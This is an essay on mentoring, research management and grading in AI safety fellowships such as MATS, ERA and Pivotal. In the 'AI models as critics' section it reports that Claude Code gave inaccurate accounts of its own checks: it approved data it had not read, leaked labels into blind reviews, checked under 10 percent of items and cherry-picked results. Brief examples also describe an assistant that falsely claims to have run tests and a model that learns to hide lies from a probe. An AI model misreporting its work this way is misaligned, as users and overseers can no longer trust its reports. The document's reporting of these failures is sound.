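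Mentors disagree more about when to drop a project. Perez tells people it is fine to switch when returns diminish, since there are always other exciting projects and it is easy to get tunnel vision. He doesn't think competition is a good reason to stop. He writes that junior researchers tend to overestimate how close other people's work is to theirs, and that if someone has published the same result, they can build on it. Turner and Cloud's participants avoid some of the problem by committing late. Those in Kane's cohort spent about five of the twelve weeks on small exploratory experiments, while Kane thinks most teams spend at most two. This left them less time for the final project, but they had spent little time on the ideas they dropped.

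Nanda, who had supervised more than 20 papers by then, wrote in *How I Think About My Research Process* that the question of when to double down and when to pivot is far from settled, which is worth remembering when a mentor sounds certain that a direction is dead. Someone on LessWrong criticized how Perez chooses projects, because they thought that starting from whatever looks quick and easy would produce very mediocre work. Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't follow his advice on choosing projects, and that the approach suits those who think some existing agendas are promising and need more people to carry them out. A mentor's verdict on a direction partly reflects the mentor's view of existing agendas.

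### Three comments on the same plan

Ines brings this plan to her mentor: "I'll train a probe on answers where we told the model to lie and answers where we didn't. Then I'll build eight new datasets, test the probe on all of them and report the average accuracy. It should take two weeks."

The plan has a serious flaw because every lie in the training set follows an instruction to lie, and none of the honest answers do. The probe could score well by detecting the instruction instead of the lie, and Ines would then have spent two weeks testing the wrong kind of detector. The average score across datasets would also hide it if the probe worked perfectly on half of them and failed on the rest.

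Ines's mentor might say, "Looks good overall. I'd think a bit more about the setup." Ines has no idea what to change, so she may add a ninth dataset, or decide the remark was a formality and start work. Her best response is to offer options, because her mentor may find it easier to pick one than to put a vague doubt into words. She can ask, "Are you more worried about the training texts or about how I measure success?" If the mentor chooses the training texts, she can ask what else differs between the two groups of answers.

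A harsh mentor might say, "This won't work. Everybody knows these probes pick up junk. I don't know why you'd spend two weeks on it." This comment is more informative than the vague one, since the probe may well pick up junk. But Ines probably hears mainly that she has been foolish, and she may abandon a good question. She can separate the factual claim from the insult by asking, "What junk would you expect it to pick up here?" If she is too upset to ask, she can write down only the claim and take it to another participant the next day. She shouldn't drop the project because "everybody knows" these probes pick up junk, since she was trying to find out what this one picks up.

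A usable comment would be, "All your lies follow an instruction to lie, so the probe may only be detecting the instruction. Before you build anything, write 300 prompts that tell the model to lie about one topic and then ask about another, where it should answer honestly. If the probe marks those answers as lies, we need a new training set. You could know by tomorrow." Ines can act on this the same evening. If the probe fails, she has lost a day instead of two weeks, and if it passes, she has a control to show anyone who raises the same doubt. The comment is also specific enough for her to disagree with. For example, she might point out that the test wouldn't work if the model keeps lying about the second topic.

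The usable comment takes perhaps a minute longer to give, but the mentor needs to have looked at the training texts. A mentor who hasn't had time for that can ask, "Apart from the lying, what differs between your two groups of answers?" Ines knows the data, so she will probably find the flaw herself.

The mentor should also leave out some criticisms. The mentee's plan doesn't mention error bars, the choice of model or how she will present the results, but a mentor who lists every fault may leave her improving charts for a probe that detects the wrong thing. The problem with the average can wait until the probe detects the right thing.

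### Encouraging or realistic

A participant in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort asked the program's community manager, who deals with conflicts and wellbeing, whether to be "more positive vs realistic" when discussing other participants' projects. Rocket and colleagues reported the question but not the answer. Participants live and work together for months, so they have a good reason to stay friendly.

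Mentors face the same choice with more at stake. The case for encouragement is strongest early on, when an idea is still rough and the participant may not have the confidence to develop it. One of Turner's former participants credited him with encouraging her to take her ideas seriously, and said that working with the team had been life-changing. But false encouragement wastes the participant's time. If a mentor in a ten-week program with weekly meetings is too polite to mention a flaw until the next meeting, the delay takes up a tenth of the program.

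Encouragement can also mislead a participant about her prospects. If Ines's mentor praises her every week and then declines to endorse her for an extension, she will reasonably feel deceived, and she will have had no chance to fix the problem.

A sensible rule is for mentors to be as blunt as the evidence allows. A mentor can be almost certain that a training set has a confound, and Ines can check it the same day, so there is no reason to soften the point. Whether a research direction will matter in two years is a forecast, and experienced researchers often disagree about such forecasts. If a mentor says "this is confounded" and "this is a dead end" in the same tone, the second claim sounds more certain than it is. It is better to say, "I'd bet against this direction, maybe three to one, because two groups have tried something similar," so that Ines can decide whether she has a reason to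 think her attempt is different.

Perez's attitude to failure makes realistic criticism easier to accept. He tells collaborators that every experiment is a win if they learn something from it, even if they wanted a different result. However, an experiment with a confound may teach them nothing about the question. Still, a mentor who welcomes a clean negative result can tell a participant that an idea has failed without implying that the participant did poor work.

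Participants usually know less about each other's projects than a mentor does, so their forecasts are less useful. But they can be honest about what they didn't understand. A comment like "I got lost when you switched datasets" helps the speaker and rarely offends anyone. When a peer spots what looks like a fatal flaw, it is kinder to raise it privately before the mentor meeting than in front of the group.

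### AI models as critics

Participants can also ask an AI model to criticize their work at any hour, without taking up a mentor's time or embarrassing themselves. But Kane's experience in early 2026 gives reason for caution. Kane used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for all coding during the program, first with Claude Opus 4.6 and later with 4.7. It wrote working code very quickly but was poor at checking experiments.

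Kane describes failures that would matter to anyone using a model as a reviewer:

- Claude reported that a dataset was good when a manual check showed that its texts barely displayed the intended trait. Sometimes it had only searched for likely words without reading the responses.
- Kane asked for a blind review, in which a second copy of the model would read a set of texts and guess what behavior they had in common. Claude often put the name of the behavior in the file name.
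- When asked to check every item in a long list, it often looked at fewer than 10 percent and stopped.
- It dismissed negative evidence as noise, picked out favorable results and missed fairly simple flaws in an experiment's design.

The reports were worded as though the checks had been thorough, so a beginner who trusted them would come to her mentor with false confidence. Kane also found that supervising the models took a lot of attention. Running two experiments at once went well, but when Kane tried four, all of them had critical logical flaws.

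These are one person's observations, and Kane expected the details to go out of date very quickly. Kane didn't try the same tasks with other companies' models, but planned afterward to have Claude and OpenAI's Codex review each other's work. The failures also involved data and experiments, and a model may be better at pointing out an undefined term in a written draft than at auditing a dataset. Nanda has used a model to draft writing rather than criticize it. He credited Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as co-author of *How I Think About My Research Process* after giving it a long voice memo and a large collection of his earlier posts.

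Participants can still benefit from a model's criticism if they treat objections and approval differently. If a model objects that Ines's probe might be detecting the instruction to lie, she can check the claim herself, and a bad objection wastes a few minutes. She learns almost nothing from a reply that the design looks sound. She should therefore ask for the five most boring explanations of her result instead of an opinion of the plan, and read the raw texts herself before she believes any audit. Kane wrote a small script to display training data in a readable format, and credits it with getting the review done at all.

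Ines can also test the model reviewing her work by hiding ten texts with known errors among a hundred good ones, giving the file a neutral name and counting how many of the ten it finds. If it finds only three, its approval of the other texts is weak evidence that they are sound. She can run the same test on a draft by planting a claim that her own chart contradicts.

If a mentee uses a model to help rule out the boring explanations before a meeting, she and her mentor can use the time to discuss whether the question is worth another week of work. She should tell her mentor which checks she did herself and which she left to the model, because a mentor who assumes that a person has read the data won't think to ask.

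## Giving participants someone other than the mentor to talk to

A participant who is stuck or unhappy has good reasons not to tell her mentor at the weekly meeting. MATS considers her mentor's opinion when deciding on extensions, and a grantmaker may ask for it later. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) reports that participants sometimes avoid telling mentors about problems for this reason.

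Mentors give worse advice when participants hide problems. Suppose Ines, a MATS participant, has lost four days to a labeling bug and tells her mentor only that her probe is coming along. Her mentor suggests a new dataset, when she needs help checking her labels.

Even participants who speak openly with their mentor may get little help with some problems. Mentors often have time only for the technical side of a project, and an excellent interpretability researcher may not know how to help with procrastination or conflict between teammates.

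### Opt-in sessions in summer 2023

MATS first hired coaches who had no say in assessing participants. In summer 2023, five coaches offered private sessions, called Scholar Support, to the 60 participants. Any participant could book one, and the coaches did not share what they heard with mentors or other evaluators. They helped participants choose between research directions, plan their careers, work more productively and talk to their mentors.

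Over the eight-week research phase, 49 participants booked at least one session and 35 returned for another. Ten people accounted for half of the 160 hours. Of the 28 who gave written feedback, 28 percent singled out career advice and 25 percent help with setting priorities. Only two (7 percent) mentioned communicating better with mentors and peers.

The sessions were popular with those who came, but eleven participants never booked, and MATS couldn't tell whether they were doing well or were too embarrassed to ask. Two participants with the same mentor might see different coaches, and neither coach would learn that both participants had the same complaint. Coaches didn't normally meet mentors, so a coach could help Ines plan three weeks of work on an idea her mentor had just lost interest in.

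Confidentiality also meant that mentors could fix only the problems participants raised with them. Rocket and colleagues thought it plausible that strict confidentiality wasted too much useful information, and planned to start summarizing participants' progress for mentors, with the participants' consent.

A reader of their account suggested telling mentors how common each kind of problem was, without naming anyone. A mentor who knows that some participants in every cohort are depressed can keep this in mind. But a mentor can't learn from such figures that Ines didn't understand last week's advice.

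### The pilot with Ethan Perez

In autumn 2023, MATS's program coordinator in London held mandatory weekly meetings with each of Perez's participants. Rocket and colleagues list four questions for these check-ins, about the project's progress, its main bottlenecks, the participant's computing needs and any feedback for Perez. The coordinator summarized the answers in a weekly report for him.

The table shows how such a check-in might go for Ines. The answers are invented, but the four topics are those of the pilot.

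| Topic | What Ines says | What her mentor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | The probe works on two datasets. She lost four days to a labeling bug and was too embarrassed to mention it. | The probe works on two datasets, after a four-day delay from a labeling bug. |
| Bottlenecks | She nodded when her mentor told her to regularize the probe, but she doesn't know how. | Ines would like ten minutes on how to regularize the probe. |
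| Computing | She will run out in two weeks. | Ines needs more computing power by the 14th. |
| Feedback for the mentor | She never gets to ask basic questions in the group meeting. | Some individual time would help. |

Suppose Ines also says that she has been sleeping badly because of an illness in her family. The manager can ask whether she wants her mentor to know. If she says no, the manager doesn't tell the mentor but can still help her plan a lighter week.

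Perez said that the notes gave him almost all the value of his individual check-ins with participants, and that he only wished MATS had started sooner. The manager who wrote the reports for him used to let participants edit them before Perez saw them, so participants had some control over what he read and could correct technical details the manager had misunderstood.

Mandatory check-ins reduce the embarrassment of asking for help. When everyone attends, turning up doesn't suggest that a participant is struggling, and participants don't have to weigh how asking for help might affect their reputation. A MATS research manager later argued that the new arrangement was more valuable than Scholar Support because staff approached everyone in a stream before anything had gone wrong.

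The fourth question lets participants criticize their mentor without doing it in person. In the following cohort, one mentor switched from group to individual meetings after a research manager passed on feedback from the participants. Another mentor told Rocket and colleagues that the manager's weekly meetings revealed small problems and dissatisfaction in time for the next mentor meeting. Without those meetings, this mentor would probably have caught them much later or not at all.

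Participants can't always stay anonymous, though. If a mentor with only two participants hears that "some individual time would help", they have an even chance of guessing who said it. A manager can reduce the risk by waiting until several participants have raised the same point, or by asking the mentor for a general review of the meeting format. Neither works when the mentor has only one participant, so the manager has to ask that participant whether she is happy for the mentor to guess that the comment came from her.

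### What the winter 2023–24 cohort reported

After the pilot, MATS made research management its main form of individual support for the winter 2023–24 cohort. Of the 56 participants who completed the final survey, 92 percent had met a research manager at least once. About 15 mentors also estimated the benefits. The table gives the answers that Rocket and colleagues published, with averages in brackets after the medians.

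| Question | Participants | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| How much more did you accomplish because of research management? | 10% (14%) | 10% (12%) |
| How many productive hours did you gain over the program? | 10 (21) | 4 (8.9) |
| What grant would have been worth as much to you? | $1,000 ($1,711) | $3,000 ($5,900) |

The averages are higher than the medians because a few people reported very large benefits. One participant said the manager had resolved major problems in the group and helped shape their career. Another realized during the manager's questioning that they were almost constantly short of sleep. Others wanted something more routine, such as a weekly recap of what they had achieved and what came next.

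MATS also asked participants whether their mentor could and would have done the same job in the same amount of time. Only 7 percent thought their mentor would probably or certainly have given them better support. All the mentors who answered said they could have provided some of the value, but 57 percent of them said they probably wouldn't have spent the time.

These figures are guesses by participants and mentors, who never experienced the program without a manager. The guesses are also not very consistent, even though Rocket and colleagues regarded the two questions as functionally similar. Accomplishing 10 percent more in a 400-hour program should be worth roughly 40 hours, but the median participant reported gaining 10 hours.

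Both answers could be accurate. If a manager persuades Ines to drop a pointless experiment, she accomplishes more in the same number of hours. But it is at least as likely that "10 percent" and "an hour a week" are natural answers for people who think something helped a bit.

Grateful participants may also have inflated their answers, because they knew these would reflect on someone who had been kind to them. Seven of the 63 participants didn't answer the survey.

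The estimates are more useful for comparison with the summer cohort, which MATS had asked many of the same questions about the opt-in coaches:

| | Opt-in coaching, summer 2023 | Research management, winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of recommending it | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.9 out of 10 |
| Median grant of equal value | $750 | $1,000 |
| Median productive hours gained | 8 in 8 weeks | 10 in 10 weeks |

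Participants rated the two services almost identically, even though MATS asked the summer questions only of people who had attended a session. The share of participants who used each service may not have changed much either. In winter, 92 percent of survey respondents, or about 52 people, had met a manager. If none of the seven who skipped the survey had met one, those 52 would be 83 percent of the cohort, compared with the 82 percent who had booked a coach in summer.

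The change most clearly benefited mentors, because the coaches had given them no information. All but one of the mentors with a research manager wanted to keep the same one, and the other wanted to try someone with a different working style. Several mentors also described specific decisions they had made because of a manager's report, such as changing the format of a meeting, and they are unlikely to be mistaken about having made them.

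### Managers who know less than the participants

One experienced researcher who was working alone told MATS that the manager's ideas for the research plan were valuable, but that the meetings were otherwise not a great use of their time. This is a reasonable complaint about a mandatory meeting. *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns more broadly that well-meaning managers can suffocate people with too much scaffolding.

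Making the meetings optional for experienced people would bring back the old problem, since a struggling researcher with a doctorate may be the least likely to ask for help. A shorter meeting is a better compromise. The manager can still ask the four questions, which take ten minutes when nothing is wrong, and use the rest of the half hour only if an answer is worrying.

A more serious objection is that some research managers don't know enough about research. When MATS asked mentors which skills their research managers should develop, 40 percent named research experience. MATS planned to hire three or four more managers for summer 2024 and decided to make previous research experience a key factor in choosing them.

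Cameron Holmes, a MATS research manager in London from the start of 2025, had spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance. In *About my Job*, Holmes writes that deep technical understanding isn't always necessary for a research manager, who can contribute a surprising amount by discussing "The Project With Alice" in the abstract and asking about priorities, collaboration and uncertainties. Holmes does think a manager needs broad knowledge of the research landscape.

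Suppose Ines tells her manager that she will spend the next two weeks building eight datasets. A manager who has never trained a probe can still ask, "Which one would you build if you only had two days?" and "What would you do if the probe failed on that one?" Those questions may lead Ines to see that she should start with one dataset. But the manager probably won't notice that every lie in her training set follows an instruction to lie. If Ines treats the conversation as a review of her method, she will come away too confident.

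Managers also have to be willing to criticize. Holmes tries to challenge participants' plans, theories of change and conclusions, but admits that this takes conscious effort. Too much support and too little criticism early in a project can lead someone to run uninformative experiments. Managers risk this because their usefulness depends on participants feeling comfortable with them. A manager who notices a possible flaw but isn't sure of it can suggest that the participant ask their mentor.

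In an online discussion, one reader suggested that managers should move from writing reports for mentors to helping participants write their own, because researchers need to learn how to keep a supervisor informed. A MATS research manager agreed that the skill is very important, but said that participants are extremely short of time during the ten-week program and can learn general skills elsewhere. The manager thought a workshop late in the program or practice during the extension might work better.

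That answer makes sense for the first few weeks. But handing over the reports takes less time than the manager suggests, because participants like Perez's already write daily updates. By week six, Ines could write the first three parts herself in ten minutes, and her manager could point out what her mentor would misunderstand. The manager should keep writing the fourth part, since Ines can't pass on anonymous criticism in a report with her name on it.

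Mentors had complaints too. One wished the research manager had been more proactive in asking for the mentor's feedback on participants. If reports go only from participants to mentors, participants have to guess what their mentors think of them, so a manager could ask the mentor every two weeks, "Is there anything you'd like Ines to do differently?" Another mentor had to contact the extension's evaluators directly because the manager couldn't answer a participant's questions about the application.

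### The community manager

Research managers report to mentors, so participants need someone else to talk to about some problems. At MATS, they could take conflicts with their mentors to the community manager, who also referred people to health services. MATS aimed to keep this help separate from assessment so that participants could ask for it without fearing it would count against them.

Participants in the summer 2023 cohort mentioned help with illness and injury, advice after uncomfortable interactions, and being able to have someone check on a person they were worried about. One participant in the winter cohort said the community manager noticed they were overworked and told them to take a break. The participant also got names of people to consult about whether their research could be misused.

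Few people used this help heavily. About half of the summer cohort and 67 percent of the winter cohort met the community manager just once, and about 15 percent of summer participants accounted for most of that cohort's meetings. The median participant in both cohorts reported gaining no productive hours, though the reported gains totaled 202 hours in summer and 170 in winter. The median estimated improvement in mental health or well-being was 2 percent in summer and 5 percent in winter.

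The medians alone are a poor reason to cut the position, because a community manager is mainly there for when something goes wrong, and most people in a healthy cohort shouldn't need much help. Several participants who had barely used the service told Rocket and colleagues that they were glad it existed. Some may have said so out of politeness, but a participant who knows where to go if her mentor treats her badly is probably calmer even if it never happens.

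The community manager also organized social events, which gave people a chance to meet before they had a problem. A small program that can't fund a separate position could give the job to an organizer who has no part in selection or extensions. It shouldn't go to the person who writes the reports for mentors. Ines might tell the report writer that a comment confused her, but if she thinks her mentor is bullying her, she needs to be sure that nothing she says will end up in a weekly summary.

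Anyone in these roles should explain at the first meeting what they pass on and to whom. A research manager could say, "I send your mentor a note every Friday, and you'll see it first. I discuss difficult situations with the other managers without using names. If you tell me something private, I'll leave it out." Otherwise, many participants would assume that everything they say is confidential or that none of it is.

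### Research management at MATS since 2025

MATS still pairs each participant with a research manager, and the two now spend substantial time together. Holmes, whose account mostly covers the extension in London, describes weekly individual meetings of about 30 minutes. The default meeting with the mentor is the same length, so a participant in London may have as much scheduled time with her manager as with her mentor.

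In a typical meeting, Holmes and the participant go over progress and well-being, discuss results, look for flaws in planned experiments and set goals for the next week. They also prepare for the mentor meeting by working out what the participant is unsure about and what she needs from her mentor. Ines might then come to her mentor with the question "Should I fix the training set or find a new one?" instead of a ten-minute account of her week.

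Outside the meetings, Holmes spends about another hour on each participant, though this varies a lot. Holmes uses the time to comment on project plans, papers and job applications, and to refine the notes for mentors, removing anything sensitive. Holmes also runs weekly sessions where London's research managers discuss anonymized examples of difficult situations, so that a new manager who has never dealt with a collapsing team can hear from someone who has.

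The research manager's job varies from person to person. MATS's managers have described their strengths by dividing 15 points among parts of the role. Holmes gave six to managing people, four to supervising research, three to managing projects and two to life coaching, and reports that colleagues divided theirs very differently. Another London manager, writing in 2026, prefers the title "research coach" and helps participants with everything the mentor doesn't cover, often including sleep. A participant who has heard about research managers from a friend in another stream may therefore expect a different kind of help.

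### ERA and Pivotal

ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, England, divided the work in a similar way in 2023, but its research managers started earlier. According to ERA, the managers hired the participants, worked with them on their proposals and helped find their mentors. Once the fellowship began, the mentor discussed the subject matter and commented on the output, while the research manager followed progress, helped remove obstacles and improved communication between mentor and participant.

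ERA's managers needed this early involvement because participants arrived without a mentor. They spent one to three hours with each participant before or early in the fellowship, mostly on the project's theory of change, and another hour or two reading documents. This helped when a project changed direction, because the participant could go back to the written argument and see which assumption was wrong.

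In the weekly hour, the manager typically worked from a prepared agenda. One agenda for the second week started with urgent questions, then covered the upcoming midpoint presentation and how the participant's goals had shifted. After some open time, the two agreed on deliverables for the next week. Setting goals together helped to expose unrealistic plans, such as a plan to use an implementation that a software library didn't have.

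Most participants answered an anonymous survey after the program. ERA reported that they valued managers who were available and proactive, and that they felt safe raising ideas and concerns. They differed on how much a manager needed to know about their subject. Most found their mentors much more useful than their managers on the content of the research, but a few said that their manager had profoundly shaped the project.

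The survey also turned up problems:

- Some participants thought the managers were too junior.
- Some wanted more unstructured time in the weekly meetings, or more meetings with the mentor and manager together.
- One participant and their manager had different levels of ambition for the project.
- One participant felt that the manager wasn't very invested in the project, apparently because their worldviews differed.

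The last case is awkward because participants would normally tell the research manager about a bad working relationship. A program needs a second person they can go to, such as MATS's community manager. ERA had several managers in the office, and participants liked being able to ask more than one of them for advice.

ERA's managers also spent much more time than they expected talking to participants by chance or on Slack. Some participants asked their managers to bring up their projects during coffee breaks. The managers assumed that others would find this stressful, so they normally waited for the subject to come up. Managers could easily ask each participant in the first week which she prefers.

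Pivotal, a fellowship in London, started with a model similar to ERA's. When it advertised for research managers for its winter 2025 fellowship, it wanted them to help select participants, refine their proposals, pair them with mentors and meet them every week.

Later in 2025, Pivotal asked applicants to apply to specific mentors so that projects would have a clear scope from the start. Applicants could still ask Pivotal to match them with a mentor, but it recommended they also apply to ERA. The change gave research managers less to do before the program. For its nine-week program in summer 2026, Pivotal promised weekly individual meetings with the mentor and weekly support from a research manager on project scope, obstacles and career plans.

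Participants rated Pivotal's program 8.8 out of 10, but Pivotal cautioned that satisfaction scores are easy to game and aren't the same as research impact. Pivotal has also written a guide to research management, which two people who have worked as research managers recommend to newcomers.

When research managers select a program's participants, as they did at ERA, some participants will probably keep seeing their manager as a judge. ERA's participants still felt safe speaking up, perhaps because selection was already over. If managers also advise on extensions, the same participants may become more careful about what they say.

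### How many participants one manager can support

ERA's managers estimated that they spent 1.5 to 4.5 hours a week on each participant. The weekly meeting took an hour and preparing for it took half an hour. Comments on drafts, conversations about ideas and careers, chance encounters and Slack added up to three hours. Holmes's meeting and follow-up work at MATS come to about 1.5 hours a week per person, the low end of ERA's range.

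Ten participants take 15 hours of a manager's week at 1.5 hours each. At 4.5 hours each they take 45, which leaves no time for other work. *Research Manager, AI Governance*, a 2026 advertisement for a part-time position in London, describes a load of 8 to 14 participants, with feedback on their drafts, methods and direction. Fourteen participants take 21 hours a week even at 1.5 hours each, so a part-time manager will have to ration comments on drafts.

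Some managers work with whole teams instead. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, a 2026 post by someone who had managed six research groups in the MARS program, describes a typical load of five groups, each with a mentor and three or four participants. Meeting with a whole team saves time, but a participant is unlikely to complain about a teammate who is in the same call. A manager with several groups should occasionally offer everyone a short private conversation.

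The MARS post cites Ryan Kidd of MATS as saying that the field doesn't have enough experienced managers, and it tries to persuade researchers to do the job for about three months. They would see how five mentors work and which mistakes teams make, and could return to research afterward. The post acknowledges that its comparison isn't meant to be fair and that the job can be emotionally taxing. Temporary managers would address the complaint about research experience, but a program that replaced them every round would lose what they had learned about its mentors.

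Programs also recruit from outside research. CBAI, which runs a fellowship in Cambridge, Massachusetts, looks for people with a background in research coordination, teaching or program management, especially those who have given developmental feedback. A former teacher may be better than a young researcher at finding out why a participant has stopped asking questions.

The cost is moderate. Pivotal advertised a full-time salary of £42,000 a year in 2024, or about £7,300 for nine weeks. With ten participants, that is £730 each, or about $950 at $1.30 to the pound, before taxes, office space and preparation. At MATS, the median participant valued the help at $1,000 and the median mentor valued it at $3,000. Mentors had about three participants each, so the two estimates add up to about $2,000 per participant. Even if both estimates were twice the true value, the help would still be worth enough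 to cover the salary.

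## Grading research plans, presentations and final projects

Research managers comment on a project every week but don't score it. MATS also collects grades. Halfway through the winter 2023–24 program, every participant had to submit a research plan, and MATS hired ten former participants to grade the plans. At the end, participants gave talks, which the audience also scored.

### What earned points in the research plan

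MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the instructions for the following cohort, kept the same split of points and shows what graders asked. Plans were two to five pages long. Participants could use bullet points, leave questions open, ask peers for comments and submit one document as a team. MATS expected the work to take five to eight hours, or about 1 to 2 percent of a 400-hour program.

The plan began with a threat model, an account of how AI could cause serious harm. The table lists shortened versions of the 2024 questions next to the median scores that Rocket and colleagues reported for winter 2023–24.

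| Part | Points | What the graders asked | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 20 | Does the plan explain the project's possible effect on the threat, whether the approach is feasible, and how little others have done? | 15 |
| Theory of change | 40 | How would the work reduce the threat? What does the plan assume, what could go wrong, and could the results be misused? | 32 |
| Planned work | 40 | Are the steps and outputs specific? Are there enough time and resources? What happens to the timeline if a step fails? | 32 |
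| Whole plan | 100 | | 76 |

The medians for the three parts add up to 79 rather than the overall median of 76, because a participant with the median score on one part may be weak on another. Rocket and colleagues interpreted the scores as showing that most participants could formulate and present a research plan effectively, but this is hard to tell from a median. The 2024 rubric lists questions but doesn't define the difference between 32 points and 24, so a 76 could reflect good plans or lenient grading.

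The rubric covers whether the planned work would produce enough information to judge the project's success, but not whether an experiment could give misleading results. A clear, well-scheduled plan for a confounded experiment could easily score 85. Participants should therefore not take a high grade as approval of their method, which the mentor is responsible for checking.

### One plan with comments

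Suppose Ines is in her fifth week at MATS. She has replaced the training set in which every lie followed an instruction to lie, and she submits a plan that says, in short:

- **Threat model:** Advanced AI may deceive the people who oversee it, which could be catastrophic. Few people work on this.
- **Theory of change:** If a probe trained on one kind of text also works on others, AI companies can use it to catch deception.
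- **Planned work:** In weeks 6 and 7, test the probe on customer-service chats. In weeks 8 and 9, improve the probe. In week 10, write a paper and give a talk.

A grader gives a participant 13 of 20 points for the threat model and writes, "Which deception do you mean? Take one case, such as a coding assistant that claims it ran the tests when it didn't, and say who gets hurt if nobody notices. Then replace 'few people work on this' with the two closest papers and what they leave open."

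She gets 26 of 40 for the theory of change, with this comment: "You assume a company would run the probe and act on an alarm. Say who would look at the alarms and what they could do about them. Also add a way this could backfire. A company might train its model until the probe stops reacting, and the model may only have learned to hide the lie. What would you tell that company?"

The planned work earns 29 of 40. "'Improve the probe' could take two weeks or two years. Name the score you need, and say what you'll do if the probe does no better than guessing on the chats. One week is short for a paper, so start writing in week 8."

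Her total is 68. She could act on each comment within about an hour, and the last one might change what she does next Monday.

A program can make scores fairer with little extra work by having all its graders score the same two plans and discuss the differences before they grade the rest. With 63 plans, ten graders and one reader per plan, each grader reads about six plans, so a participant's score depends heavily on how strict her grader is.

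### Scores for ten-minute talks

MATS ended its winter 2023–24 program with a two-day symposium of ten-minute talks. It had previously held the talks in two rooms on a single day, and it added a day so that nobody had to choose between simultaneous talks. Staff helped participants rehearse, and weekly lightning talks gave them low-stakes practice. MATS also held a "PowerPoint Karaoke" evening, at which participants presented someone else's slides.

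Listeners could give up to 50 points for "what", 30 for "why" and 20 for style. Participants, alumni, MATS staff and members of the local AI safety community submitted scores. Each talk received at least four evaluations, and the average was 15.

Suppose a listener gives Ines 38 points for what she did and found, 20 for why it matters and 17 for style, 75 in all. Useful comments would be:

- **What:** "You showed an average over five datasets. I couldn't tell whether the probe failed on one of them. Show all five bars."
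- **Why:** "You explained deception for two minutes and never said who would use the probe. Cut the first minute and add that."
- **Style:** "I couldn't read the prompt on slide 4. Show one line of it."

She can use all three before she presents the work elsewhere.

Rocket and colleagues report an overall score of 86 out of 100, but call it a median in their summary and an average in the body of the text. Both could be true if the scores were bunched together, or one label may be a mistake. The previous cohort's talks also averaged 86, under a rubric with the same three parts. Since the two cohorts had different people and projects, the matching high scores suggest that the number mostly reflects how a friendly audience uses a 100-point scale. Many listeners had lived and worked with the speaker for weeks.

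Small differences in score between talks mean even less. If listeners' scores for the same talk have a standard deviation of ten points, the standard error of the average is about 2.6 points with 15 listeners and 5 points with four, so a talk that scored 88 may not have been better than one that scored 84. Written comments help the speaker more than scores do, and an organizer could ask each listener for one sentence on where they got lost.

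### When a grade can also decide an extension

According to Rocket and colleagues, MATS used the grades for research plans to give participants constructive feedback, to measure its own success, and "occasionally" to inform decisions about extensions. But they also write that the executive team based those decisions on the grades, mentors' endorsements and outside funding, so it is unclear how much the grades counted towards an extension.

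The plan could also affect the other two criteria. Many participants reused parts of it in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, and MATS treated a grant as an outside judgment of their research. In 2024, MATS told participants that the mentor's assessment remained the main criterion, but that they should assume the mentor would read the plan and take it into account. A weak plan could therefore lower Ines's score, hurt her chances of a grant and make her mentor less enthusiastic.

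This probably makes participants less candid, though nobody has measured it. The rubric rewards some honesty, because a plan earns points for stating its assumptions and the ways it could fail. Ines gains by admitting that a model might learn to evade her probe. But if she has begun to think her results suggest the question isn't worth another month, writing that down would undermine the case for her planned work in a document that her mentor and a grantmaker may both read. She is likely to mention the doubts she can answer and leave out this one, which she most needs help with.

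MATS gave mixed instructions for the research plan. The plan was meant to make participants evaluate their projects critically, but MATS also modeled it on an ideal grant application and wanted participants to learn to explain their work "persuasively and tactfully" to funders. Both skills are useful, but few people can practice them in the same document.

The argument for attaching consequences to research plans is that participants otherwise neglect them. Rocket and colleagues reported that some participants in summer 2023 put little effort into their plans because they weren't applying for an extension, or already had funding and didn't expect the plan to matter much. Some mentors told participants to put their research first. That cohort lost the most points on the threat model and the theory of change, which busy experimenters are most tempted to rush.

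Applicants for a MATS extension faced a moderate risk of rejection. The program accepted 25 of 33 in summer 2023 and 36 of 50 the following winter, with two more decisions pending. Mentors were rarely the obstacle. In summer 2023, they rated their enthusiasm for a participant's continued research at 7 out of 10 or higher in 94 percent of cases. When mentors strongly support almost everyone, a plan grade can matter more than its place on the list suggests.

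A program can keep the effort and recover much of the candor by splitting the plan in two:

1. In week 4, participants hand in a draft. Someone with no say in extensions comments on it within a week and gives no score.
2. The draft includes a short answer to "What would make you drop this project?" Participants delete it from later versions.
3. In week 7, they submit the version that counts, and different people grade it.
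4. Before anyone starts writing, the program explains who will read each version and what they will use it for.

This resembles AI Safety Camp's system of draft and refined proposals. If commenting on each draft took 45 minutes, ten alumni could cover 63 drafts in about 47 hours total, or less than five hours each.

Earlier comments would help even without the split. In 2024, plans were due on July 19 and MATS promised feedback "by the end of the summer program." Comments that arrive in the last week can improve a grant application or a paper, but they come too late to prevent a participant from spending three weeks on the wrong experiment.

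MATS followed up on the 36 people who received extensions after the winter program. About 75 percent published their research as a paper, a post or code. Of the 18 who answered five months afterward, 61 percent worked full-time on AI safety and three had no job. These figures cover only people MATS accepted, so they can't show whether the grades and endorsements picked the right people.

### Grants and confidence in applying for them

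In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 42 participants applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for an extension, and the fund supported 30 of them (71 percent). At the start, 69 percent of participants felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and at the end 82 percent felt confident or very confident.

Rocket and colleagues credited the redesigned research plan and the workshops around it with making grant writing less of an obstacle. The plan may well have helped, since participants spent hours on questions similar to the fund's. But neither figure shows how much the grading helped.

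The 42 applicants had already passed a selection that admitted 15 percent, and they had experienced mentors. Thomas Larsen, a grantmaker from the fund, had held a workshop to explain how the fund makes decisions. Applicants with those advantages might have won grants without seeing a grade. There is also no success rate for similar applicants who hadn't written a plan.

People were invited to base their confidence partly on the strength of a possible proposal, which would be stronger for almost anyone after ten weeks of research. It is also hard to credit the redesign because the previous cohort, which used an older version of the plan, changed by nearly the same amount, from 70 percent unconfident to 80 percent confident. That cohort also had graded plans and a workshop on grant applications, so the similar results don't show that grading had no effect.

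A program could test whether its comments on research plans help participants win grants. It would randomly choose half the participants to get their comments before the grant deadline and give the other half theirs just after it. Both groups would have written a plan and attended the same workshops. With about 40 applicants, only a large difference in grant results would be detectable, but participants could also say which parts of their applications they had changed because of the comments.

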